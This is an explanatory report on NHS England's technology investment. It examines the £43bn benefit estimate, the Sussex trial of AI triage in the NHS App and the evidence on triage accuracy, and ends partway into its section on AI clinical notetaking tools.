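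Only about a third of the frontline productivity money is capital, so most of the rest should be available for day-to-day costs such as trainers and project staff. But software subscriptions come out of the same money, and a trust can put off a training course more easily than it can cancel a contract.

Hoeksma called the two changes "massive" and expected them to take time, especially with so many digital posts unfilled. NHS England's own technology committee was also concerned about plans to speed up digital programmes, and wanted these concerns resolved before NHS England committed substantial money (Bailie, 2026, *Board Committee updates*). It wanted every significant technology investment to have a named owner, accountable for the changes in working practice needed to produce the benefits. It also found that detailed work on the requirements for neighbourhood technology, meaning the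 systems for care close to home, had not begun because there was "no clear vision to design against". This was in March 2026, the same month that the plan to give community services half of the frontline money came to light.

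## How was the £41bn benefit figure calculated, and how firm is it?

On 4 July 2026, NHS England promised £41bn of benefits over a decade without showing how it had reached the figure. It published a breakdown six weeks later in *Estimated impact of the £10 bn investment in NHS’s technology*, which raised the estimate to £43bn by March 2036. NHS England says it routinely updates the figure as new evidence comes in, but it did not explain the £2bn increase.

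For each of the seven programmes in the breakdown, NHS England gives the number of separate benefits it counted and a confidence percentage or range. The percentage is the share of a benefit that NHS England kept after allowing for doubt.

| Programme | Estimated benefit | Benefits counted | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People-facing services | £15.9bn | 71 | 20% to 95% |
| Frontline productivity | £15.3bn | 36 | 2% to 30% |
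| Transforming and connecting care | £5.7bn | 49 | 5% to 70% |
| Core infrastructure | £4.8bn | 19 | 30% to 90% |
| Federated Data Platform | £782m | 43 | 20% to 70% |
| Establishing operational excellence | £739m | 38 | 10% to 90% |
| Cyber improvement | £135m | 5 | 60% |
| Sum of the seven | £43.4bn | 261 | |

The two largest programmes, which include triage and notetaking, account for 72% of the total. NHS England gives no separate figures for triage and notetaking, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the £43bn depends on AI.

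NHS England included a programme only if its business case had full approval or was about to get it. The core infrastructure programme did not yet have full approval, and without it the total is £38.6bn, below July's £41bn headline figure. However, the Federated Data Platform figure covers benefits only to March 2031, so it is low compared with the ten-year figures for other programmes.

### From hours saved to pounds

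Many of the benefits are savings in staff time. NHS England estimates how many hours a change will save and multiplies them by the hourly cost of the staff involved. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), which contains the Treasury's rules for this kind of estimate, includes pension contributions, national insurance and allowances in that cost, as well as pay.

NHS England values other benefits the same way. If patients go home sooner, it multiplies the bed days released by the cost of a bed day. It values each missed appointment avoided at the cost of that appointment, and lower carbon emissions at a set price per tonne. For better health and wellbeing, which are harder to price, it uses measures such as quality of life or reduced use of services.

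NHS England then multiplies each benefit by its confidence percentage, spreads it over the years in which it is expected to arrive, and discounts it by giving less weight to later years. For example, the UK government's *Estimated impact of the introduction of the single patient record* assumes a 5% saving on prescriptions and models it at 50% confidence, which leaves 2.5%.

Suppose a tool saves 10,000 clinicians 50 hours a year each, and an hour of their time costs £40. At full use it saves 500,000 hours a year, worth £20m, or £100m over five years. The assessors have 25% confidence in the benefit, which cuts the £20m a year to £5m. Clinicians take time to adopt the tool, so it delivers only part of the benefit in the first two years.

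| Year (invented example) | Share of full benefit | Benefit after confidence adjustment | Discount factor | Present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | £1.0m | 1.0000 | £1.00m |
| 1 | 60% | £3.0m | 0.9662 | £2.90m |
| 2 | 100% | £5.0m | 0.9335 | £4.67m |
| 3 | 100% | £5.0m | 0.9019 | £4.51m |
| 4 | 100% | £5.0m | 0.8714 | £4.36m |
| Total | | £19.0m | | £17.4m |

Only the discount factors are real. They come from HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026).

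These steps reduce the £100m to £17.4m. The confidence adjustment removed £75m, the slow start £6m and discounting £1.6m. If the assessors had chosen 30% instead of 25%, the result would have been £20.9m, so a five-percentage-point difference in their judgement changes the result more than discounting does.

### Discounting is not an inflation adjustment

Discounting gives later benefits less weight because people prefer to have them sooner. When NHS England published its breakdown, the Treasury's standard rate was 3.5% a year, so analysts divided a benefit arriving in year *t* by 1.035 to the power *t*. The rate had three parts: 0.5% for impatience, 1% for the risk of a catastrophe that would disrupt everyone's plans, and 2% because people will probably be richer in future, so an extra pound will matter less to them. For effects on health, analysts left out the 2% and used 1.5%.

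In its breakdown, NHS England wrongly describes discounting as a way "to remove the effects of inflation". Discounting is a separate step. HM Treasury tells analysts to take inflation out first and discount afterwards, and warns that adding the two rates together gives a wrong answer.

This may only be a mistake in the explanation, since NHS England also says it followed the Green Book. If its analysts did rely on discounting to deal with inflation, they left price rises in the benefits. With inflation at 2%, that would overstate a steady ten-year benefit by about 9%, or roughly £3.5bn of the £43bn. If they removed inflation twice, the total would be too low by a similar amount. NHS England could settle this by publishing the yearly figures.

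The Treasury has since cut the discount rate from 3.5% to 3%, the University of York (2026) reports. It announced the cut on 4 September, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). The change followed an independent review by Freeman and Groom (2026), *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, who thought the Treasury's assumption about how fast people would get richer was out of date. James Murray had appointed them in December 2025, when he was a Treasury minister.

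At a 3% discount rate, a steady ten-year benefit is worth about 2% more, so the figure in NHS England's next update could rise by nearly £1bn even if the tools save no more time. Freeman and Groom also recommended ending the separate discount rate for health. That would reduce the value of future health benefits, unless analysts also assume that people will value health more highly as they get richer.

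### How much depends on the confidence percentages

NHS England kept no more than 30% of any frontline productivity benefit, so the programme's £15.3bn in the table must originally have been at least £51bn. The same calculation for all seven programmes gives an original total of at least £83bn. NHS England therefore cut its original estimates by nearly half at a minimum, and probably by much more.

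That large reduction counts in the estimate's favour. The result also isn't absurdly large, since £43bn over ten years is £4.3bn a year, less than 2% of the health department's annual budget. But when one adjustment removes most of a benefit, the estimate depends heavily on who chose the percentage and how. For example, raising a 2% confidence figure to 4% doubles that benefit.

Under UK government rules, public bodies should base these percentages on how the results of their earlier projects compared with the forecasts. Bodies without such evidence can use the Treasury's generic values. NHS England acknowledges that its own evidence would be ideal, but says it used experienced assessors and workshops. That is understandable for AI notetaking, which the NHS has never rolled out nationally before, but less convincing for patient record systems, which it has been buying for years.

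It is also unclear what a confidence of 2% means. If it is the chance that the benefit arrives in full, multiplying the benefit by it gives an average over good and bad outcomes, and the real result could easily be lower. NHS England's description of its calculations as "prudent and conservative" fits better if the assessors deliberately chose percentages lower than the ones they believed.

The Treasury asks analysts to put a range around their central estimate and to test what happens when key assumptions change. NHS England published a single total with no range. With 261 benefits, some errors will cancel out, as some tools do better than expected and others do worse. But many of the benefits depend on the same conditions, such as staff using the tools and systems exchanging data. NHS England's *Preparing the NHS for digital-by-default* reports that 93% of trusts have an electronic patient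 record but only 30% have data flowing fully in both directions. It also says that technology alone does not deliver the benefits. If trusts are slow to connect their systems, many of the estimates will be too high at once.

Some benefits may also overlap. Within people-facing services, NHS England expects patients to book fewer GP appointments because they can see test results in the app, and to use less GP time because they can refer themselves to some services. It also expects pharmacies to take over contraception consultations. Each of these savings is plausible, but NHS England does not explain how it avoided counting the same GP time more than once.

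The £5.7bn for connecting care is hard to check against what ministers have published. They forecast that the Single Patient Record would save a little over £20m a year on medicines, or about £200m over ten years, which is less than 4% of the £5.7bn. Fewer hospital admissions and A&E visits would add to that, but most of the £5.7bn probably comes from saved staff time and the planned genomic record, and NHS England has not put a figure on either.

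### Why most of the gain is not cash

The UK government distinguishes two kinds of benefit that have a money value. A cash-releasing benefit changes what a public body spends or receives, for example by reducing its wage bill. A non-cash-releasing benefit does not. For example, if a nurse saves an hour of typing and spends it with patients, the patients gain, but the trust still pays for the hour.

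NHS England says most of the frontline productivity benefit is staff time, none of which it counts as a cash saving for now. The time would save cash only if trusts employed fewer people or hired fewer agency workers. The programme's cash savings come from lower running costs and less waste, mainly through cloud hosting and systems that track medicines electronically from prescription to patient. Merging corporate IT services, as part of the core infrastructure work, should also save some cash.

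NHS England does not publish how much of the £43bn is cash. But its list of benefits for people-facing services is also mostly time savings, with a few exceptions such as cheaper messages to patients and fewer prescriptions sent by courier. Most of the £43bn is therefore probably not money the NHS could spend on something else.

The benefit is still worth something, because clinicians' time is most of what a health service can give patients. But multiplying hours by pay assumes that every saved hour is spent on something at least as valuable as the wage. Five minutes saved here and there may not be enough to see another patient, and whether saved time can shorten waits is a separate question.

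Estimates like this are also a poor basis for a budget. The government had earlier put the gains from digitising all public services at £45bn a year. When an MP asked why this figure was missing from the 2025 Spending Review, Darren Jones, then a Treasury minister, called it a long-term estimate of potential benefits (Jones, 2025, *Public Sector*).

One of the cash savings looks questionable under the Treasury's rules. NHS England expects to pay GP practices less once it removes patients who should no longer be on their lists, but the practices would lose whatever the NHS saved. The Treasury calls this an economic transfer, which by itself makes society no better off, and says analysts should either count both sides or leave it out. The sum is probably small, and NHS England does not say how it handled the transfer.

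### Why £41bn divided by £10bn is not a return on investment

The benefits come to about £4 for every £1 of funding, but most of them will not be cash. Some go to patients as better health, and others to society as a whole, such as lower carbon emissions.

The £10bn is also the wrong cost to compare with the £41bn, because it covers three years and the benefits run for ten. Someone will have to pay for licences, support and training between 2029 and 2036. Trusts will also spend their own money and lose working hours to staff training. However, part of the £10bn keeps existing systems running, and it is unclear how much of the £41bn comes from those systems. The two figures also aren't directly comparable because NHS England discounted the benefits, while the £10bn is a cash budget.

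The Treasury's formal measure is the benefit-cost ratio, which divides a project's discounted benefits to society by its discounted costs to society over its whole life. Analysts must also compare the project with "business as usual", meaning what would have happened without it. This comparison matters for notetaking tools because some trusts and GP practices were buying them before the national programme began, and some others would have followed. The breakdown includes neither costs nor a description of business as usual.

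Dividing benefits by cost can be misleading, as the cyber programme shows. Its £135m of benefits is less than half of the £279m budget in the plan leaked in March, but NHS England also expects the programme to reduce risk by around £1.2bn over ten years and does not count that reduction as a benefit. Better protection against attacks on hospitals may well be worth the cost. The Treasury warns that a project with a benefit-cost ratio below one can still be good value, and tells officials not to use these ratios to compare projects with different aims.

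NHS England says each investment has a full business case, which should contain the proper ratios. Departments must publish business cases within four months of Treasury approval for projects in the Government Major Projects Portfolio, a list of the largest and riskiest projects. If any of the seven programmes are on that list, outsiders should eventually be able to check the sums.

### The leaked forecast, and two different halves

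The official estimate is higher than the one in the unpublished delivery plan. In March 2026, Digital Health News reported that the plan forecast a productivity benefit of £36.6bn over ten years, though Jon Hoeksma of Future Health Intelligence put the figure at £36.8bn. By August the total was £43bn, about 17% higher.

The March forecast was for productivity, meaning staff time and running costs, while the August total also includes better health and lower emissions. NHS England had also added the Federated Data Platform to the list, but that explains only £782m of the difference.

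The expected source of the savings seems to have changed too. In March, most were to come from notetaking, better use of patient record systems and automating routine work. In August, the programmes that best match those sources, frontline productivity and core infrastructure, made up £20.1bn, less than half of the total. NHS England may have become less optimistic about these tools, or it may have added benefits from the NHS App that the March plan did not count.

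The March plan also shows when the benefit was due, which the August breakdown doesn't. The plan expected £8.2bn in the first four years and the other £28.4bn, or 78%, in the six years after that. The average annual benefit would have to more than double, from about £2bn to £4.7bn. Even if everything goes to plan, most of the benefit will arrive after the current funding has run out, and it will be years before anyone can tell whether the forecast was right.

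The leaked plan and the July press release both contain a figure of about half, but the two figures measure different things. According to the plan, digital investment would deliver 49% of the productivity improvement targeted in the 10 Year Health Plan between 2026 and 2030. The press release's "around half of the commitments" is a count of promises that involve technology.

The UK government's *Impact statement 10 Year Health Plan* describes the plan's proposals as "at different stages of development and specificity", with many left for local organisations to design. NHS England could therefore deliver the easier half of the commitments and still miss most of the productivity gain.

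### Weaker evidence for the AI tools

In August, NHS England acknowledged that it had less confidence in its more innovative services, such as AI notetaking and AI triage, and said the evidence for them was weaker.

In July NHS England said that notetaking was "proven" to cut the time clinicians spend on admin in outpatient appointments. The March plan went further and called the productivity case for it proven. These statements can be reconciled up to a point, because a trial can show that a tool saves time in one clinic without showing what it will be worth across England over ten years, which is what the £43bn figure estimates. But the press release gave no indication that NHS England had doubts.

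NHS England responded to the weaker evidence by saying that "patients expect us to be adopting these technologies at speed" and that it would keep studying the benefits during the rollout. Patients' expectations do not affect how much time the tools save, so they are not a reason to believe the estimate. There is still a decent case for moving quickly, because waiting for perfect evidence would delay the benefits if the tools turn out to work.

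NHS England also argues that the Green Book suits digital projects badly. It cites the UK government's 2025 *Performance review of digital spend*, which NHS England describes as finding that the Treasury's methods "seek unrealistic up-front certainty" about plans and benefits. This is a fair complaint about software, which teams often build in stages and change as they learn. But one of the review's remedies was new guidance on how to apply Green Book principles correctly to digital projects, so it did not dismiss the method. And if certainty about benefits is unrealistic in advance, NHS England should have been more hesitant about putting £41bn in a press release without a range.

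The chancellor announced a review of NHS productivity and AI in his Budget on 28 October (Pye, 2026, *Budget 2026*). The review may provide an outside check. On the same day, HM Treasury updated the Green Book with its new approach to discounting, so the £43bn is now based on an out-of-date version of the rules.

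## How does the NHS App's AI triage tool work, and what did the Sussex trial show?

### One request, from first message to reply

Suppose a patient with a sore red patch on her leg opens the NHS App instead of phoning her GP practice, and describes the problem in her own words. The triage tool asks how long she has had it, whether it is spreading and whether she has a fever, basing each question on her earlier answers. It may also ask for a photo. It summarises her symptoms for a clinician at the practice, who uses the summary to work out what might be wrong and how soon someone should see her. The practice then phones or texts her with the next step. The patient is invented, but the steps match HTN's report on the Sussex trial.

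NHS England has given differing accounts of whether a clinician reviews every case. In July it said the tool "either directs" patients to a service or informs clinicians, so software alone would apparently direct some patients. But in HTN's account of the Sussex trial, a clinician reviews the summary before the patient hears back, and Clow and Hope also promised clinical review. The University of Oxford and the research institute RAND Europe are evaluating AI triage for the government. Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) write in the evaluation protocol, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, that final decisions currently remain subject to human review.

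For now, a clinician almost certainly decides. There may be exceptions for obvious emergencies, since leaving someone with crushing chest pain waiting for a text would be dangerous, but NHS England has not published the rules.

Routing by software alone, as in Clow and Hope's prototype, is more of an ambition. Whether a clinician reads every request affects the benefits as well as safety, because each reading takes clinical time, even when the patient is advised to visit a pharmacy.

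Rapid Health's Smart Triage is already more automated and gives patients an instant result. According to the NHS Innovation Accelerator, a request made in the app at most other practices usually goes to the practice's inbox, where a receptionist or doctor sorts it, with a target of 24 hours.

### The company behind the tool

NHS England did not name a supplier in July, but it is probably Visiba. The University of Oxford is running a separate study at Wealden Ridge, the practice that hosted the NHS England trial, in which patients use the company's product, Visiba Triage, through the NHS App. The study began in March 2026, after the NHS England trial had ended, so the practice could have changed products in between, though that seems unlikely.

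The national tool may still use something else. Liz Clow, NHS England's digital products director, said in March 2026 that the organisation was working with "third party technology to work out what the right solution is", and that the pilot practices had already been buying AI triage for themselves (Pulse, *‘GP in your pocket’ AI function necessary to meet patient demand*). IBM, which helps NHS England deliver the app, also lists "smart triage" among the features of its next phase. Visiba (2026) responded to the national rollout on 9 July by announcing a sharper focus on AI for access to healthcare, which is consistent with Visiba being the supplier but doesn't prove it.

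Visiba Triage gives clinicians an urgency rating and a list of possible diagnoses with probabilities, according to Visiba's entry in a government software catalogue. The rating uses an eight-level adaptation of the Manchester Triage Scale, which many emergency departments use to rank patients. Levels 1 to 3 mean someone should assess the patient within an hour, level 4 means the same day, levels 5 to 7 range from the next day to a month, and at level 8 the patient may be able to manage without an appointment. Visiba also offers "configurable levels of automation", so moving from clinician review to automatic routing could partly involve changing settings.

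The catalogue price of £2 to £3 per transaction gives a rough idea of what a national service might cost. NHS England's *NHS App Roadmap* counts about 3.5 million visits a month to the online consultation services patients reach through the app. If every visit became a paid transaction, the bill would be £84m to £126m a year. The real figure could be much lower, because some visits don't end in a request and a national buyer should get a discount. It could also be higher if the tool attracts people who now phone.

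### Fixed questions and learned patterns

NHS 111, the national phone and online service for urgent medical advice, also asks patients questions. They follow a fixed tree, like a flow chart that clinicians have drawn in advance, so two patients who give the same answers get the same next question and the same result. This makes the system fairly easy to check, because a clinician can follow any branch to its end. But NHS 111 cannot see or examine patients, and Shaw and colleagues note that when information is limited, it may send people to a higher level of care than they need as a precaution.

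Newer systems combine rules like these with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in large numbers of past cases. They can estimate which conditions fit the patient's answers so far and pick a question that helps to distinguish between them. The rules serve as a safeguard, for example by marking certain symptoms as urgent whatever the machine learning model predicts. These combined systems work better when patients describe things in their own words, but it is harder to work out why one patient got a lower rating than another.

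Companies use the word "AI" for both approaches. Rapid Health's Smart Triage is labelled AI, but a comparison from BCS (2024), the professional body for computing, describes it as customisable rules with "no machine learning", though it may have changed since. A practice that buys an "AI triage" product therefore needs to ask which kind it is, because a badly written rule will fail in the same way every time, while a learned system may fail mainly with patients unlike those in its training data.

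Neither approach necessarily uses the patient's medical record. Most triage relies on the symptoms a patient reports at the time, but the same breathlessness may be far more worrying in someone with heart failure. The Oxford study at Wealden Ridge, called Intelligent Navigation, is testing a system that also uses the record. The patient answers questions in a text chat while the system draws up a summary, which includes relevant parts of the record and a score from Johns Hopkins University for how complex the patient's health is. The assessment takes under three minutes, according to the University of Oxford.

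The £709,630 study runs until August 2027 and will measure waits for same-day care, continuity of care and value for money. Those are better measures than the length of a phone queue. But the results will arrive at most eight months before the national deadline, and they will apply fully to the national tool only if it also reads patients' records.

### What NHS England reported from Wealden Ridge

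The trial ended months before the July announcement. In January, HTN's *NHS App roadmap highlights pilots integrated services appointments prescriptions messaging* (2026) listed an AI triage trial in a GP surgery among recently completed projects. NHS England was then moving on to a trial across a larger area, according to Global Government Forum's *NHS App Roadmap highlights latest pilots, priorities and plans* (2026).

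NHS England reported that the number of people queuing on the phone at the practice fell by 29%, and that patients remained as satisfied as before. Dr Ragu Rajan, the senior partner, said the tool had not replaced clinicians' judgement but had "given us back the time to use it".

Pulse pointed out that NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand had moved from the phone to online requests, or whether the practice's overall workload had fallen. NHS England also gave no satisfaction scores, no dates for the "before" and "after" periods, and no safety results, such as how often the tool underestimated a patient's urgency. The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* noted that nobody had independently published the 29% figure. NHS Surrey and Sussex's local announcement, *AI tool trialled in Sussex among those accelerated by the NHS*, repeated the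 figure without adding any data.

Without the underlying numbers, the size of the 29% fall is unclear, since it could be a drop from seven people to five or from 70 to 50. The dates matter because practices are usually busier in winter, so comparing different seasons could make the tool look better or worse than it is. The trial covered a single practice and NHS England mentioned no comparison practice, so other changes, such as an extra receptionist answering the phones at 8am, could also have shortened the queue.

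Wealden Ridge was probably not a typical practice either. A Dr R Rajan, presumably the same person, co-wrote an earlier evaluation of Visiba Triage that the company published. It took place at a partnership that also had four sites but just over half as many patients. If that partnership was Wealden Ridge at an earlier date, the staff already knew the software, and the trial may mostly have tested the effect of putting it inside the NHS App. A practice new to the software might see a bigger fall in its phone queue, because it has more room to improve, or a smaller one, because its staff would still be learning the system.

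In March, Clow said NHS England was piloting the tool with "a couple of GP practices", but in July NHS England reported results from only one.

### How the queue can shrink while the work grows

Consider an invented Monday morning at a GP practice, before and after it introduces an AI triage tool.

| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People queuing on the phone | 100 | 71 | Down 29% |
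| Online requests | 30 | 80 | Up 167% |
| All requests | 130 | 151 | Up 16% |
| Clinician time on online requests, at 3 minutes each | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | Up 2.5 hours |

Twenty-nine of the 50 extra online requests come from people who used to phone. The other 21 come from people who would previously have given up, gone elsewhere or waited to see whether they got better. The phone queue therefore falls by the same amount as in Sussex, but the practice has 21 more requests to deal with.

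Receptionists save time by taking 29 fewer calls, but clinicians spend an extra two and a half hours reading summaries, as long as 15 ten-minute appointments. The practice could still save time overall if enough of the summaries let clinicians resolve the problem without an appointment or shorten the appointments that follow, but nobody outside the trial can tell whether that happened at Wealden Ridge.

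More requests aren't necessarily bad. Some of the people who used to give up at 8am were presumably ill, and a practice that hears from them is doing its job better. But NHS England is promoting the tool partly to manage demand. Clow told Pulse that "the money isn't there" to meet demand by the old methods. A tool that uncovers more of it could make that problem worse.

### Two kinds of mistake

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, for example by offering a routine appointment to someone with sepsis. Over-triage is the reverse, such as sending someone with a bad cold to A&E. Under-triage can kill patients, while over-triage mostly wastes time and fills up services that other people need. A developer can usually reduce one by accepting more of the other. For example, a tool that sent everybody to A&E would never under-triage anyone, but it would be useless for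 sorting patients by urgency.

Clinician review should catch some under-triage, but perhaps less than it seems. If a practice works through requests in the order the software suggests, a patient rated too low goes towards the bottom of the list, so the clinician reads the most dangerous mistakes last. A practice can reduce this risk by having someone look briefly at every request soon after it arrives, though this takes up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

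Over-triage would undermine the main argument for the tool. NHS England wants to move people away from GPs and A&E when a pharmacy would do. If the software is as cautious as NHS 111, it may send some of them to a GP or A&E unnecessarily.

### How accurate is AI triage?

Shaw and colleagues put the accuracy of digital symptom checkers at roughly 48% to 90%. That range covers older tools, many of them public websites with no link to a GP practice, so it is a poor guide to what the NHS is introducing now.

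People without medical training often misjudge how urgently a patient needs care. In *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons*, a 2021 study, 91 laypeople judged the urgency of 45 short written cases. They were right 61% of the time, rated 24% of cases as more urgent than they were, and rated 16% as less urgent. A tool with a fairly high error rate could therefore still do better than people deciding for themselves whether to call. It is less clear how software compares with an experienced receptionist or nurse, and Shaw and colleagues say this needs more research.

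Online symptom checkers vary widely in how well they recognise emergencies. *Evaluating the use of red flags by online symptom checkers* (2025) tested four of them by entering written descriptions of 14 emergencies into each, twice. On average the checkers recognised 77% of the emergencies, with the worst recognising 52% and the best 93%. These figures are rough because the test used only 14 emergencies, but the gap between products is large enough to make the choice of supplier a safety decision.

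*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (2026) tested a newer AI assistant that gives advice directly to patients. At least three doctors rated each simulated case, and researchers compared the assistant's advice with the doctors' view.

| Type of mistake | Cases | Rate | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case rated too low | 28 of 406 | 6.9% | 5% |
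| Non-urgent case rated too low | 56 of 305 | 18.4% | 15% |
| Case rated too high | 40 of 364 | 11.0% | 30% |

The assistant passed only the over-triage test. To pass, a rate had to be below the limit even at the top of its margin of error. This is a demanding standard, but the two under-triage rates were themselves above the limit.

At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 hypothetical requests were urgent, the tool would rate about seven urgent patients too low and 99 other patients too high. The reason to keep a clinician involved is that some urgent patients would be rated too low.

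Evidence from real patients is more reassuring, though limited. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29%. The 2% comes from a study that counted only mistakes that could cause harm, so under-triage may vary less between tools than the range suggests.

None of the studies in the review reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage. But the three that supplied under-triage rates covered only 126 to 877 assessments each, and serious harm is rare enough that samples this small could miss it. Even if 877 assessments produced no serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about one in 300, which would be far too high for a tool that handles millions of requests.

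The review also shows that patients do not always go to the service they are directed to. In one study, 53% of the people whom the software rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have ignored good advice, and others may have been right to ignore bad advice.

### Evidence on the tools GPs already use

Much of the evidence on specific products comes from the companies that sell them. The main source for Visiba Triage is *AI enabled triage at the front door of primary care*, an evaluation by Painter, Leung and colleagues that Rajan apparently worked on. They ran the software on 336 patients who would previously have got a same-day appointment. It rated only 27% as needing to be seen that day or sooner, 60% as able to wait until at least the next day, and 13% as possibly able to manage with self-care.

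If those ratings were right, a practice could free up most of its same-day appointments, but not most of its appointments overall, because the 60% would still need to see someone later.

Clinicians agreed with 95.8% of the software's non-urgent ratings. Painter and colleagues say this figure covers 336 cases, but that is the total number of patients, and the software rated only about 246 of them as non-urgent. If the roughly 14 disagreements were all among those 246, agreement was about 94%. The clinicians could also see the software's ratings when they gave feedback, which may have swayed them, and the evaluation did not track which patients became seriously ill.

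Painter and colleagues say the tool provides "continual learning" from clinicians' feedback. Shaw and colleagues write that no AI devices that learn continuously are in use in UK healthcare. Both can be true if Visiba uses the feedback to build the next version and doesn't change the tool while a practice is using it.

Rapid Health's figures are more striking. The NHS Innovation Accelerator, which supports the company, reports 47% fewer phone calls at peak hours and a cut in the average wait for an appointment from 11 days to 3. It cites data from practices using Smart Triage, including an independent evaluation by Health Innovation Kent Surrey Sussex, a regional NHS-backed body. The cut in waiting time is 73%, the same percentage BCS reports for routine waits at a single practice, The Groves, so the average may come from that practice alone.

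PATCHS AI, another tool used by GPs, is being tested in a much larger study. The tool suggests how urgent a request is, what it is about, which member of staff should handle it and whether they should do so by phone, online or in person, according to a copy of the trial registration on Syfrah. Veeva's *Improving the accuracy of artificial intelligence triage in primary care* gives the expected number of patients as 226,821. The researchers are comparing practices that use the AI with practices that don't, but they did not assign practices at random, so those that chose the AI may already have been better run or under more pressure.

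NHS England's *Transforming care through modern general practice and population segmentation* describes how the Brookside Group Practice combined a fourth product, Anima, with the Johns Hopkins score to give patients a red, amber or green rating. NHS England presents this as good practice. The case study is a useful example of how to set up such a system, but because it was chosen for its success, it can't show how often the ratings are wrong.

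### People who can't or won't use it

About a quarter of people in England don't have the NHS App, and not everyone who has it can use it to describe an illness. Shaw and colleagues say the patients most likely to struggle are those with little digital experience, poor English, a disability, an unreliable internet connection or complicated lives. Many of them are also more likely to be ill. Researchers call this a "digital inverse care law", after the older observation that the people who most need care tend to get the least. Even confident users run into forms that time out or offer no answer that fits.

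Patients can still phone, and Clow and Hope mention help with the app in local libraries. In the Intelligent Navigation study, a trained receptionist will go through the questions with patients who can't use the app. This last measure is probably the most valuable, because it puts everyone in the same queue. People who phone then get through sooner and lose nothing, whereas they could be worse off if the practice sorted app requests by urgency and gave callers whatever was left.

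AI triage could also help some people who do badly under the current system. Shaw and colleagues mention that software can work in several languages, and that some patients find it easier to type something embarrassing than to tell a receptionist. Pritesh Mistry of The King's Fund said in The Next Web that the NHS must make sure that relying more on technology does not exclude people.

Other patients could use the tool but may not want to. In a Health Foundation survey of 8,000 patients and 2,000 NHS staff, 49% said they would use My NHS GP, according to Pulse. Tim Horton, the foundation's deputy director of policy, said the public supported many of the proposed uses of the app but was less keen on those involving AI. He said the NHS should monitor who takes them up.

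That 49% is a reasonable result for a service that hardly anyone had tried. People might also feel differently about a tool that sends their answers to their own practice than about the instant advice promised in the 10 Year Health Plan. Still, the survey is a reason not to assume that most requests will move to the app. If half of patients keep phoning, practices will have to run both systems for years.

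### The Oxford and RAND Europe evaluation

Shaw and colleagues' evaluation of AI triage, aimed mainly at the Department of Health and Social Care, should finish by the end of January 2027. The team wants to find out how practices use AI triage now, how well it works, what good practice would look like, and how NHS England could build it into the app without making access less equal or causing new safety problems.

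It will review research and products, interview 25 to 30 patients, professionals and other experts, and watch six to eight members of practice staff at work with the tools, including, if possible, staff at two of NHS England's pilot sites. Patients, clinicians, companies and officials will then take part in five workshops. Watching staff should be especially useful, because earlier research found that digital triage creates hidden work in reviewing and redirecting requests, which phone queue figures don't measure.

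The evaluation team aims to advise on how to introduce AI triage well and how to monitor it, including what evidence should lead a practice to stop using it. That advice would be useful before a national launch, but the evaluation won't show how often the tool gets urgency wrong. Its literature review excludes papers solely about technical accuracy, as well as research on children, who make up a large share of worried calls to GPs. NHS England would need a separate study that follows patients after triage to find out whether the tool is safe. There is also the question of who would be liable for a missed emergency.

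### London

NHS England's roadmap, last edited on 22 July 2026, lists the London stage under current work as "trialling AI-assisted triage across London". It also lists "exploring ways to scale" triage to the whole of England. The press release, published less than three weeks earlier, had described the London stage as part of a rollout following a successful trial. The roadmap's wording seems more accurate, since NHS England was still working out how to expand triage nationally after it had announced the date.

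NHS England could use the London rollout, with more than 200,000 patients, to answer many of the questions the Sussex trial left open. It could introduce the tool at some practices before others and compare them, measuring online requests and clinicians' time as well as phone queues. It could also check how many patients with low ratings ended up in A&E within a few days. In July it neither announced plans to do any of this nor named the supplier.

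## How do AI notetaking tools work, and how much clinical time do they save?

### From conversation to clinical note

After triage, patients may also encounter AI in the appointment itself. Suppose a woman sees a hospital specialist about joint pain. The doctor asks to record the conversation with an AI notetaking tool, and she agrees. Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, turns the transcript into a draft clinical note and perhaps a letter to her GP, leaving out small talk. The doctor reads, corrects and approves the draft, which then goes into the electronic patient record.

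Notetaking is harder for software than dictation, which doctors have long used for their notes. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* explains that dictation software writes down what the doctor deliberately says to it, while a notetaking tool also has to interpret a conversation. The notetaking tool can therefore omit a detail, attribute a remark to the wrong person or make something up.

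Clinicians control the style of the note through a template, which they build by hand or base on an old, anonymised note. Templates caused a lot of trouble in the main NHS evaluation, Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Clinicians often trusted the transcript but disliked the note the tool made from it. One team wanted terse bullet points full of abbreviations but got long sentences.

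The tools can only record what people say, so clinicians began describing examination findings aloud instead of writing them down. Some findings are hard to say in front of a patient, and one team dictated those after the patient had left.

In the clinics where researchers asked for written consent, 92% of 1,158 patients agreed to the recording. Of the 89 who refused, 24 were worried about the technology and 17 didn't want an observer in the room.

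### Why NHS England wants the tool inside the patient record

With a standalone tool, the clinician may have to copy the approved note, paste it into the record and fix the layout, which is why Rob Thompson prefers tools built into the record. Clinicians in the Great Ormond Street evaluation also complained that the tool could not draw on the patient's history because it had no link to the record. Some clinicians ran it as a web page in the background, and it occasionally logged them out partway through a consultation and deleted the recording.

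*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes a tool at Stanford Health Care in California that is linked much more closely to the patient record system, Epic. Doctors record the conversation in Epic's phone app, and within minutes a draft note appears in the record, divided into the patient's history, the examination, the results, and the assessment and plan. Another section confirms that the doctor told the patient about the tool and checked the note.

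Thompson told Digital Health News that in hospitals, AI notetaking that isn't integrated with the record "doesn't work". This seems to conflict with the study NHS England relies on most, in which clinicians used a tool that ran alongside the record, without full integration at every site. If the study's results are sound, a standalone tool can save time. Integration would probably save more, but a trust with an older record system may be better off with an imperfect tool now than with a long wait for a suitable one.

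### The Great Ormond Street evaluation

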